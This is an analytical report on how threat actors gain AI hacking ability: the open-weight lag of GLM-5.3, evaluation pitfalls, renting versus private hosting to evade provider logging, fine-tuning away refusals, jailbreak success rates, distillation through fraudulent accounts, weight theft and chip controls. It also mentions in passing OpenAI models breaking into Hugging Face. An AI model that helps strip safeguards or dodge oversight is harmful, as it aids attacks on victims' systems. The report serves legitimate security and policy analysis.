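Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment on real software, the Firefox browser. GLM-5.3 started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working exploits for six releases. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the cost at about $1,000 per release. The result falls short of level 3 because the developers had already found the flaws. But it is more worrying than an attack on old software, because even a careful user could not yet have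 installed the fix.

### Working out one lag by hand

Epoch AI publishes a cyber index that combines several hacking benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores needed to calculate GLM-5.3's lag:

| Model | Cyber index | Release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 157 | March 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | 160 | Announced August 2026, weights available in September |
| GPT-5.5 | 162 | April 2026 |
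| Claude Mythos Preview | 165 | April 2026 |

GPT-5.4 had not reached 160 in March, but GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had both passed it in April. The first leading models at GLM-5.3's level therefore date from April, which puts the lag at four months in August. For an attacker who needed the weights and had to wait until September, the lag was five months. Matching GLM-5.3 with GPT-5.4, the nearest model below it, would add one month to each figure.

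Epoch AI's own headline figure is longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 16 October 2026) places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI seems to count those months back from October, when it made the comparison, rather than from GLM-5.3's release, since March and April are seven and six months before October.

Both counts are correct, but they measure different things. Four or five months is how long an ability took to spread from a closed model to one that anyone could download, while six or seven months is how old the best open-weight model's abilities were when it was checked. That age keeps growing until a better open model appears, and then it drops. Someone who compared Epoch AI's figure with AISI's four months for GLM-5.2 might conclude that open-weight models were falling behind again, even though the lag from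 release to release had barely changed.

The gap had not shrunk, and the leading models had since improved. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on the index, eleven points above GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how testers run a model. GLM-5.3 scored 3.8 per cent on ExploitBench when Japan's AI Safety Institute first tested it, well below its predecessor. The logs showed that on 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never called the tool that grades its work. The testers then changed three harness settings related to whether the model could reason and see its earlier reasoning, and the score rose to 52 per cent. They could not determine which change was responsible.

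Scores on the same benchmark can vary between testers. In the table, CAISI's September figure uses the best of three attempts at each flaw, while the Japanese testers allowed only one.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | 21% | – | 38% |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | 24% | – | – |
| Z.ai, August 2026 | – | 54% | – |
| CAISI, September 2026 | – | about 61% | – |
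| Japan's AI Safety Institute, first settings | 18% | 4% | 33% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, revised settings | 21% | 52% | – |

If the Japanese institute had stopped after its first run, it would have reported that Chinese open-weight models were getting worse at exploits. Such errors usually make trailing models look weaker than they are, because a poor harness is much more likely to hide an ability than to create one. AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its harness to them. The Japanese institute adds that attackers can freely change a model's tools and instructions, so failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not prove that the model lacks it.

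Extra attempts raise a score too. Three independent tries increase a 20 per cent chance of success to 49 per cent. Irregular's three scenarios out of 13 and CAISI's best of three are therefore better guides to what a patient attacker might achieve than to how reliable the model is. The samples are also small. With 13 scenarios, one more success raises the result by almost eight percentage points, and AISI's narrow tasks include only eight at expert level, where a difference between leading models would matter most.

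A larger time or token budget can widen the gap between models. In a timed test that Z.ai reported, GLM-5.3 completed 105 exploit-building tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 went from 181 to 247. The extra four hours raised GLM-5.3's total by 24 per cent and Mythos 5's by 36 per cent, so a two-hour test would have shown a smaller gap. GLM-5.2 similarly kept up with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until the attack became long. On AISI's narrow tasks, however, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens did not change which closed models each open-weight model matched. Budgets seem to matter most when a task takes many steps.

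Familiar test material is harder to correct for. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that reviewers examined. Closed models also draw on memorised code, so this does not necessarily distort the measured lag, but it makes all of these models look better at finding flaws than they would be on unfamiliar software.

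Open-weight models appear to benefit more from familiar tests than closed models do. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its own unpublished programming test. *how far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the general gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of hacking, a four-month lag on public tests would mean an actual lag closer to eight months. But private tests may underrate Chinese models, according to the post, because testers often use outside hosting companies to run them, and poor hosting may lower the scores.

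AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards off. This is the right comparison for an analyst who wants to know when an ability has spread beyond the company that first had it. The practical gap is smaller for a criminal with an ordinary account, because the public version of a closed model may refuse work that a downloaded model will do.

AISI's ranges had no defenders, which helped both leading and trailing models, so the measured lag could be about right even if the absolute results overstate the models' abilities. The measured lag would be too short if stronger models were also harder to detect or better at recovering after a defender blocked them, but these tests can't show whether they have either advantage.

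Release dates add a final uncertainty, because developers finish models before they publish them. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the lag between public models understates how far a follower is behind the best model in existence. A state may also be able to get a follower's model before its release date. Z.ai had a working GLM-5.3 by 14 August, weeks before anyone could download it, and a state able to obtain it directly from the company would not have had to wait until September.

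## Renting or downloading a model

Few threat actors can get a model from its developer before release, but almost any of them can rent or download one afterwards. They can rent a closed model through an account with the company that runs it, or download an open-weight model and run it privately. Downloading gives them privacy, but the model is usually some months behind those they could rent.

### Renting a closed model

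Someone who rents a model sends every request to the provider's computers. An agent reveals far more to the provider than a person asking questions does, because its harness returns the result of every step to the model. A provider that studies the record of an intrusion can see the instructions, the machines the agent found, the weaknesses it tried and often the data it took. The provider also has the customer's name, payment method and network address, though any of these may be false.

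Providers run automated filters that block suspicious requests, and their staff investigate what the filters miss. Providers can also ban users and, as AISI points out, repair a safeguard after somebody gets around it. One suspicious account may lead investigators to others with the same payment details or pattern of use. But a banned user can open a new account. Providers also know less about who their customers are than about what those customers ask for, a weakness that the American licence rule of June 2026 exposed at Anthropic.

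An attacker can also buy access from a reseller, who holds accounts with the provider and passes customers' requests along. The provider then sees the reseller's details and many customers' requests mixed together, which makes any one customer harder to identify. In April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee began an inquiry with the House select committee on China. As part of this inquiry, the Homeland Security Committee reports, citing federal investigations, that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. Those developers wanted to copy the models, but an intruder could use the same kind of access.

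Even a provider that reads a request often can't tell whether it is criminal. Security professionals whom companies pay to break into their systems need the same help from a model as an intruder does. The hacker in the OALABS case met little resistance after presenting the work as authorised testing. Uren concludes that a provider would have to know the user's intent, which the request does not reveal. One way to learn more about users is to make them register. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

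### What logging deters

Losing an account does a criminal little harm. An intelligence service has more to fear, because the provider can study the account's logs long after the operation and learn the service's methods and targets. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic used the operators' working hours as evidence that they were Chinese.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe compares this to hiding in a panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching. Saxe thinks the risk of exposure had helped keep attackers from fully using AI agents. Saxe argues that GLM-5.2 removed that risk because it was the first open-weight model that users widely trusted with long tasks. An attacker could easily train it to accept any request and then run it on eight chips "in a warehouse somewhere", where no provider would keep a record.

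The claim about the model's ability is fairly well supported. Saxe cites users who rated GLM-5.2 close to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which is higher than CAISI's tests placed it. But the argument requires only an agent about as good as Opus 4.5, and AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 on a long simulated attack.

The claim about deterrence is harder to check, because nobody can count the operations that attackers decided against. One counterexample is GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, which used an American service despite its logging. Logging didn't deter the OALABS hacker either. That person's identity came out through files left on a hacked server, Uren writes, not through the providers' logs. Open weights probably make the most difference to cautious state services that had held back from renting, and the least to attackers who were already doing so.

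Saxe also expects a black market in hosted open-weight models, like the existing markets for stolen passwords and malicious software. Its customers would avoid the American providers' logs, but the criminal host could keep logs too, so a careful state would still have good reason to run models on its own machines.

### The cost of running open weights

AISI estimated that one attack run of 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use the prices developers advertise for their own services, not the cost of private hosting. They also cover an attempt rather than a completed attack, and the two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, stalled well before the end.

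AISI's other comparison is fairer because it covers only tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a separate pairing, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. When GLM-5.2 came out, security researchers were already worried that advanced hacking ability was becoming much cheaper, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

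Private hosting requires chips with enough memory to hold the model. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists 753 billion parameters. The model uses only about 40 billion of them for any one token, but the selection changes from token to token, so all of them must be in memory. How much memory they need depends on how precisely each one is stored. The table gives the figures for Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip with 141 gigabytes of memory.

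| Version | Memory for the weights | H200 chips to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, two bytes per parameter | 1,506 GB | 11 |
| GLM-5.3, one byte per parameter | 753 GB | 6 |
| GLM-5.3, half a byte per parameter | 377 GB | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash (320 billion parameters), one byte each | 320 GB | 3 |

The agent's current work also takes up memory. A standard server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes, which is enough for the one-byte version with about a third of the memory to spare. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, which is the same size, in that form because Z.ai seems to serve it to customers that way, and found no significant loss of performance. Stronger compression reduces the hardware needed further but usually reduces quality somewhat.

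Such a server is cheap to rent. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) cites an Anthropic estimate that 2,200 hours of chip time cost about $4,400, or $2 an hour. At that rate, an eight-chip server costs $16 an hour, or about $11,500 for 30 days. An attacker in RAND's lowest tier, with $1,000 to spend, could rent it for about 62 hours, and one in the second tier, with $10,000, for 26 days. H200s may cost more than $2 an hour, which would shorten both periods, but the expense would still be trivial for an organised criminal group, let alone a state.

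The main benefit of private hosting is privacy. It does not necessarily save money. AISI estimated that a GLM-5.2 run costs $46, which would pay for less than three hours of the server, so an attacker saves money only by keeping several agents running at once.

Cloud companies, governments, large firms and many research universities own servers of this kind, and the cloud companies rent them out by the hour. Renting one leaves a customer record and a payment trail, but the cloud company does not normally see what the customer asks the model. An actor without access to Nvidia's chips could use Huawei's Ascend processors. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* lists software that runs GLM-5.2 on them.

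Hosting a model this large also takes skill. One reader of Saxe's article suggested that this difficulty, together with monitoring by outside hosting companies, explained why DeepSeek's V4 models had not caught on with criminals.

### How well the safeguards held

Open-weight models refuse some requests. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks when UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July. AISI describes its own tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the refusals did not last.

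The testers left the models' weights unchanged, so these results show the safeguards at their strongest. Someone who holds the weights can alter them to weaken the safeguards. According to Vonk, Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3 for about $4,400 and estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The change cut the model's refusal rate for clearly harmful requests from more than 90 per cent to between 2 and 12 per cent. The altered model did as well as before on science questions, which suggests that the change did little damage to its other abilities.

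The House committees also put the cost of removing the safeguards at a few thousand dollars. Their figure may not be independent of Anthropic's findings on GLM-5.3, which they cite in the same passage. Most attackers don't need to pay this, since modified copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, according to Vonk.

In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, three simple techniques for getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards worked between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk points out that the comparison is uneven, because two of the three techniques need a kind of control over the model that Anthropic does not give its customers. The result is good evidence that keeping the weights closed protects a model, but weaker evidence that Anthropic trains its models to refuse more reliably than Z.ai does. The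 OALABS hacker's success with older closed models is another reason for caution.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and immediately offered it through its own services, but held back the weights. The company had built the model by training GLM-5.2 further, and it wrote in the model card that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during that training. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a Wired article, quotes the company's announcement, which acknowledged "clear dual-use risks". Z.ai planned to spend two weeks testing and strengthening the safeguards while selected security partners evaluated the model under controlled conditions. During that time, only vetted partners could use the most sensitive exploit functions, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding,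 Cybersecurity*.

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. The delay was therefore something of a precedent, but it probably achieved little. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

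The partners had two weeks to look for flaws and report them, but that is a short time to fix them, as the backlog of unpatched flaws from Mythos Preview had shown.

Z.ai released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash while the full model's weights were still pending, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Vonk reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of exploits. The run took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

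### The dispute over open release

Defenders have already found some use for open-weight models. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards stopped leading American models from helping. Z.ai says its models have found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-hosting company Vercel, expects GLM-5.3's low price to benefit security work, and Nvidia has formed an alliance to promote open models for defence.

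Organisations that depend on an open-weight model also know that no supplier can change or withdraw it. AISI uses model weights in some of its own safety research, but warns that releasing a highly capable model creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. GLM-5.3's model card listed 37 compressed versions and about 410,000 downloads in a month, though one user may account for many of those downloads.

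Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in August that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills would significantly accelerate the threat. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open-weight models. If that is right, persuading one company to withhold its weights would still leave other capable models available to download.

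Both sides have money at stake. OpenAI sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open ones.

GLM-5.3 has completed several exploits on ExploitBench, so Kimi K3's earlier failure to complete any no longer supports the view of some defenders of open release that the danger has been slow to appear. The Batch cited that failure in August when it suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat.

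Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, made a stronger argument on 6 October. He noted that more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He thinks this weakens the case for a ban (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

But attackers have used other open tools. Researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August. In late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks. The House committees, citing public reports, say the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

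Some advocates of spreading the technology do not deny that attackers will benefit. Saxe argues that restricting the best models hurts defenders more than attackers, because defenders have been fixing AI-discovered flaws much faster than attackers have been exploiting new ones. Uren thinks governments cannot win the fight to keep dangerous models from criminals and would rather they improve the security of their own and private systems. Both arguments are more persuasive for organisations that can repair their software quickly than for those that run old systems or have no security staff.

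Lambert's observation is worth taking seriously, but a month is a short time to find an intrusion, and private hosting makes detection slower. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 because the attackers were using its service. If a similar group ran GLM-5.3 on its own server, the first evidence would have to come from a victim, who might notice the intrusion without learning which model had carried it out.

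## Extracting, stealing or training a model

An actor who rents or downloads a model gets only what its developer has chosen to offer. States and large companies can also copy a closed model's abilities by questioning it on a huge scale, steal its weights, or train their own model. Each option takes money, specialists and computing power that most criminals don't have.

### How distillation works

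Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The current dispute is about companies that secretly distil a competitor's model against its terms of use.

To distill Claude, a lab first needs access to it. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese labs go through resellers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). One reseller ran a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so closing any single account did little to cut off access.

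The lab then needs prompts that draw out a particular ability. Anthropic's example is a request to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Some prompts may have come from the labs' own customers. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot AI, of misusing their users' data in this way.

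Finally, the lab trains its own model to reproduce the answers. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The sum is small when the student gives a high probability to each token the teacher generated. The lab needs only the teacher's text for this, not its weights or training data.

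A student model learns more from answers that include the reasoning behind them. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. The teacher can grade the answers, as DeepSeek had Claude do, and it can also write the tasks. A student trained this way learns from its own attempts, so it could in principle overtake its teacher.

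### The reported scale of extraction

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it told American senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts to generate nearly 29 million more (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

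The figures Anthropic published in September were larger still. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives them for five companies. The figures cover different periods, so daily averages make them easier to compare.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1,640,000 |
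| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

All of these counts come from Anthropic. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, cautions that nobody has independently verified such counts. Anthropic based its February attributions on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' sightings of the same operators. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of it.

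Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reported distillation attacks in February, and Google cited one that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. On 8 September America's NSA, FBI and CISA alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, as Caixin Global (2026) reports. They also said the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

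China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to hold China back. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the article was published. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common, but Tian's defence does not address the charge of fraudulent accounts.

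### How much of the Chinese models' progress distillation explains

The American agencies described distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. In the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), published on 20 November, two committees of the House of Representatives similarly found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee lists classified briefings, talks with American developers and the agencies' advisory among the report's sources. The finding may therefore add little independent public evidence to the accusations above.

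If each of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens, the total would be 151 billion tokens, about half of one per cent of the roughly 30 trillion on which a developer might train a base model. At $25 per million tokens, Anthropic's list price for output from Opus 4.5, they would have cost about $3.8 million. Long agent sessions would yield more, but extraction on this scale still could not replace the first and largest stage of training. It is more useful afterwards, when a developer teaches the base model to reason, write code and use tools. An attacking agent needs all of these abilities, which Anthropic says the labs targeted.

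Hacking skill may be harder to extract than coding skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is why Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did well on general tests but completed no exploits on ExploitBench. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a set of Claude's answers would contain few examples of exploit-building. This explanation assumes that Moonshot distilled Claude. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, but the test scores can't confirm that, because a lab that had spent little effort on hacking would get the same results.

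The filters also let a lot through. The hacker in the OALABS case met few refusals, and a lab could have collected examples of the same ordinary hacking work. The models best at building exploits were harder to access, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes only one misuse case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that case was distillation.

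GLM-5.3 is the best test of these arguments. It scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released two months earlier. Z.ai credits the gain to further training on an unchanged base model, in controlled environments where the model practised finding flaws. This is plausible because a program can automatically check whether an exploit works, so a model can learn from its own successes without being shown the answer.

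But the unchanged base model doesn't rule out distillation, because a teacher model's outputs help most during further training. The 17 days of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Z.ai fall almost entirely between the release of GLM-5.2 and the announcement of GLM-5.3. The exchanges could have supplied practice tasks, grades or examples of good coding. They are less likely to have supplied the exploits, given the filters and the restrictions on Mythos Preview.

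Distillation therefore probably explains a fair part of the Chinese models' skill as coding agents and a smaller part of GLM-5.3's jump in ability to build exploits. SCSP, which is critical of the Chinese firms, accepts that they have made real engineering gains and that benchmarks cannot separate those gains from the effects of distillation.

Better evidence of how heavily Chinese models depend on Claude may come soon. In October Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, according to EconoTimes. A lab would then need 10 to 100 times as many exchanges to collect the same amount. If the dependence is heavy, Chinese models' progress should slow over the following months. If they keep pace, the House committees' finding will look too strong.

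Even a successful distillation campaign is a limited route to an advanced attack, because the lab has to wait until it can access the teacher model, then collect the data and train. The wait for access can be short. Within 24 hours of a new Claude release, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. American law did little to prevent this in mid-2026. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) points out that export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation.

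### What stolen weights would give an attacker

A thief who copied a closed model's weights would get the whole model at once, possibly before its release. The developer could not read the thief's requests, filter the answers or cut off access. The model would still refuse some requests because of its training, but removing those refusals should be cheap for a state, as it was for the testers who altered GLM-5.3.

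Someone who stole a model would not get the means to make the next one, so the stolen copy would fall behind newer models. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, a copy of Mythos Preview stolen in April 2026 would have been six points behind the leaders by October, but still five points ahead of GLM-5.3. The thief would also need chips to run the model and a harness suited to it.

The size of a model file helps defenders somewhat, because a large file takes longer to steal. Closed developers rarely publish the size of their models, but Kimi K3, whose size is public, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Copying that much over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about six hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take 26 days, which would give defenders much more time to notice.

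### RAND's security levels and the December 2026 reviews

RAND's 2024 study of model weight security paired its five tiers of attackers with five security levels. A developer at a given level can probably stop attackers in the matching tier and below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Matching tier |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | OC1 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | OC2 |
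| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | OC3 |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | OC4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | OC5 |

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

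Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. The objection is partly reasonable, because outside reviewers could overlook good defences, but they could just as easily overlook weaknesses.

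Whether either company has reached SL4 matters more than its exact rating, and Anthropic largely agrees with its critics on this question. Faisal writes that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use chains of new zero-days from the scope of its safeguards. The company added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers.

Better security would slow the developers down. Rosen says they would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). A company that did this while its rivals did not could fall behind. That may be why Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, wants the government to require stronger protection.

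This evidence shows that a developer could not rely on stopping a leading intelligence service's routine operations, which cost up to $10 million each on RAND's scale. For a state with such a service, stealing a leading model would cost far less than training an equivalent one. The evidence does not show that anyone has stolen a leading model, but the lack of a known theft is only mildly reassuring because advanced state intrusions often go undiscovered for years.

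### Training a frontier model

Developers seldom publish the cost of a current frontier model, but older figures and growth rates allow an estimate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a cost of $100 million would grow to between $800 million and $4.3 billion in three years.

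Computing power leads to a similar figure. In January 2025 the US government chose 10²⁶ operations as the threshold above which it would control the weights of closed models. An Nvidia H200 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. The run would then need

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. That is roughly 29,000 chips working for 100 days, at a cost of $139 million if each chip costs $2 an hour. A model trained with ten times as many operations would need 290,000 chips for the same period and cost about $1.4 billion.

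These sums cover one successful run and leave out failed experiments, salaries and the data centre itself. Those extra costs help explain why Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier models. Every other state has to share the rest or rent from those two. The House committees found that state investment funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers sustain heavy losses.

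An actor who wants only a better hacking model can train an existing base model further. Z.ai more than doubled its model's ExploitBench score in two months this way. Others can now do the same with the published weights of GLM-5.3, and this should cost a small fraction as much as training a new base model. They would still need suitable practice environments, many chips and people who have run this kind of training before. Z.ai already had all of these, so two months is probably close to the shortest time an outsider could hope for.

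### What chip controls have and have not slowed

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and later extended the rules to countries that might pass the chips on. A framework issued in January 2025 would have gone much further by giving 18 close allies preferential access, capping the computing power that most other countries could import, and adding export controls on closed model weights. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

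The gap between American and Chinese models has not closely tracked these rules. SCSP estimates from an Epoch AI chart of general ability that the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then rose to 9 by November. Yusuf Mahmood, in testimony to the House Select Committee on China, called R1 the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack. Whether or not he is right, R1 appeared more than two years after the first chip controls, so the controls had not kept Chinese developers far behind.

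Anthropic, which supports the controls, replies that distillation makes them look weaker than they are. It argues that Chinese labs have used the outputs of American models to make up for missing chips, and that they also need advanced chips to distil on a large scale. They do need chips for that, but the claim that distillation hides the controls' effect is hard to test, because slow Chinese progress would count as evidence that the controls work and fast progress as evidence of distillation.

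The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (April 2026) described legal and illegal Chinese efforts to acquire frontier technology. Kratsios later alleged that Moonshot AI had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips despite the export controls. If that is true, Moonshot's Kimi K3 is evidence that chips are getting past the controls, and we can't use it to judge what a Chinese lab could achieve without the restricted chips.

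Export controls on chips probably limit how many large models Chinese companies can train and how many agents they can run at once. They do much less to stop an attacker from using an existing model, because a single server is enough to run GLM-5.3. Woodward and Rogoyski compare open-weight models to encryption software in the 1990s, which spread despite American export controls because anyone could copy it. Chips are harder to copy, so controls on them are more likely to delay new models than to keep existing ones from spreading.

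### The five routes compared

An actor can combine these routes, for example by downloading an open-weight model, extracting practice tasks from a closed one and training the open-weight model on them. In the table, the figures for extraction and training are rough estimates, and those for theft are RAND's limits for the two highest tiers of attackers.

| Route | Time needed | Money | Secrecy | Who can use it |
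|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent a closed model | Hours or days after release | About $85 for a long attack run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | Low, because the provider can read every request | Almost anyone, until the provider closes the account |
| Download open weights | Four or five months behind the leading closed model, then days to set up | About $11,500 a month for a private server | High | Skilled criminals, companies and states |
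| Extract by distillation | Probably months after gaining access to the teacher | Millions of dollars, plus the chips for training | The provider may detect the campaign, but the finished model is private | AI companies, and states that work with them |
| Steal the weights | Up to a year for a routine state operation, several years for a top-priority one | Up to $10 million, or up to $1 billion at top priority | High if nobody notices the theft | Leading intelligence services |
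| Train a model | Two months or more to improve an existing base; years to build a team and data centre for a new one | Roughly $0.8 billion to $4 billion for a new frontier model | Large data centres are hard to hide, but the model can stay secret | For a new frontier model, a few American and Chinese companies, and governments that work with them |

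## What an attacker needs besides the model

A lone criminal and a state intelligence service can both download GLM-5.3 and get the same test scores from it, yet mount very different attacks. A test gives the model a working harness, a chosen target and often a foothold inside the network, all of which a real attacker has to find, and the defenders in a test do nothing. A real operation also needs servers that can't be traced to the attacker and people who can tell true results from false ones.

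### What a good harness can replace

According to Aspen Digital, the technology programme of an American policy institute, the security engineer Niels Provos used a harness to manage Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both on general sale, and reproduced findings credited to Mythos Preview. AISLE says its own harnesses, running widely available models, have matched or beaten Mythos Preview's results in some open-source programs.

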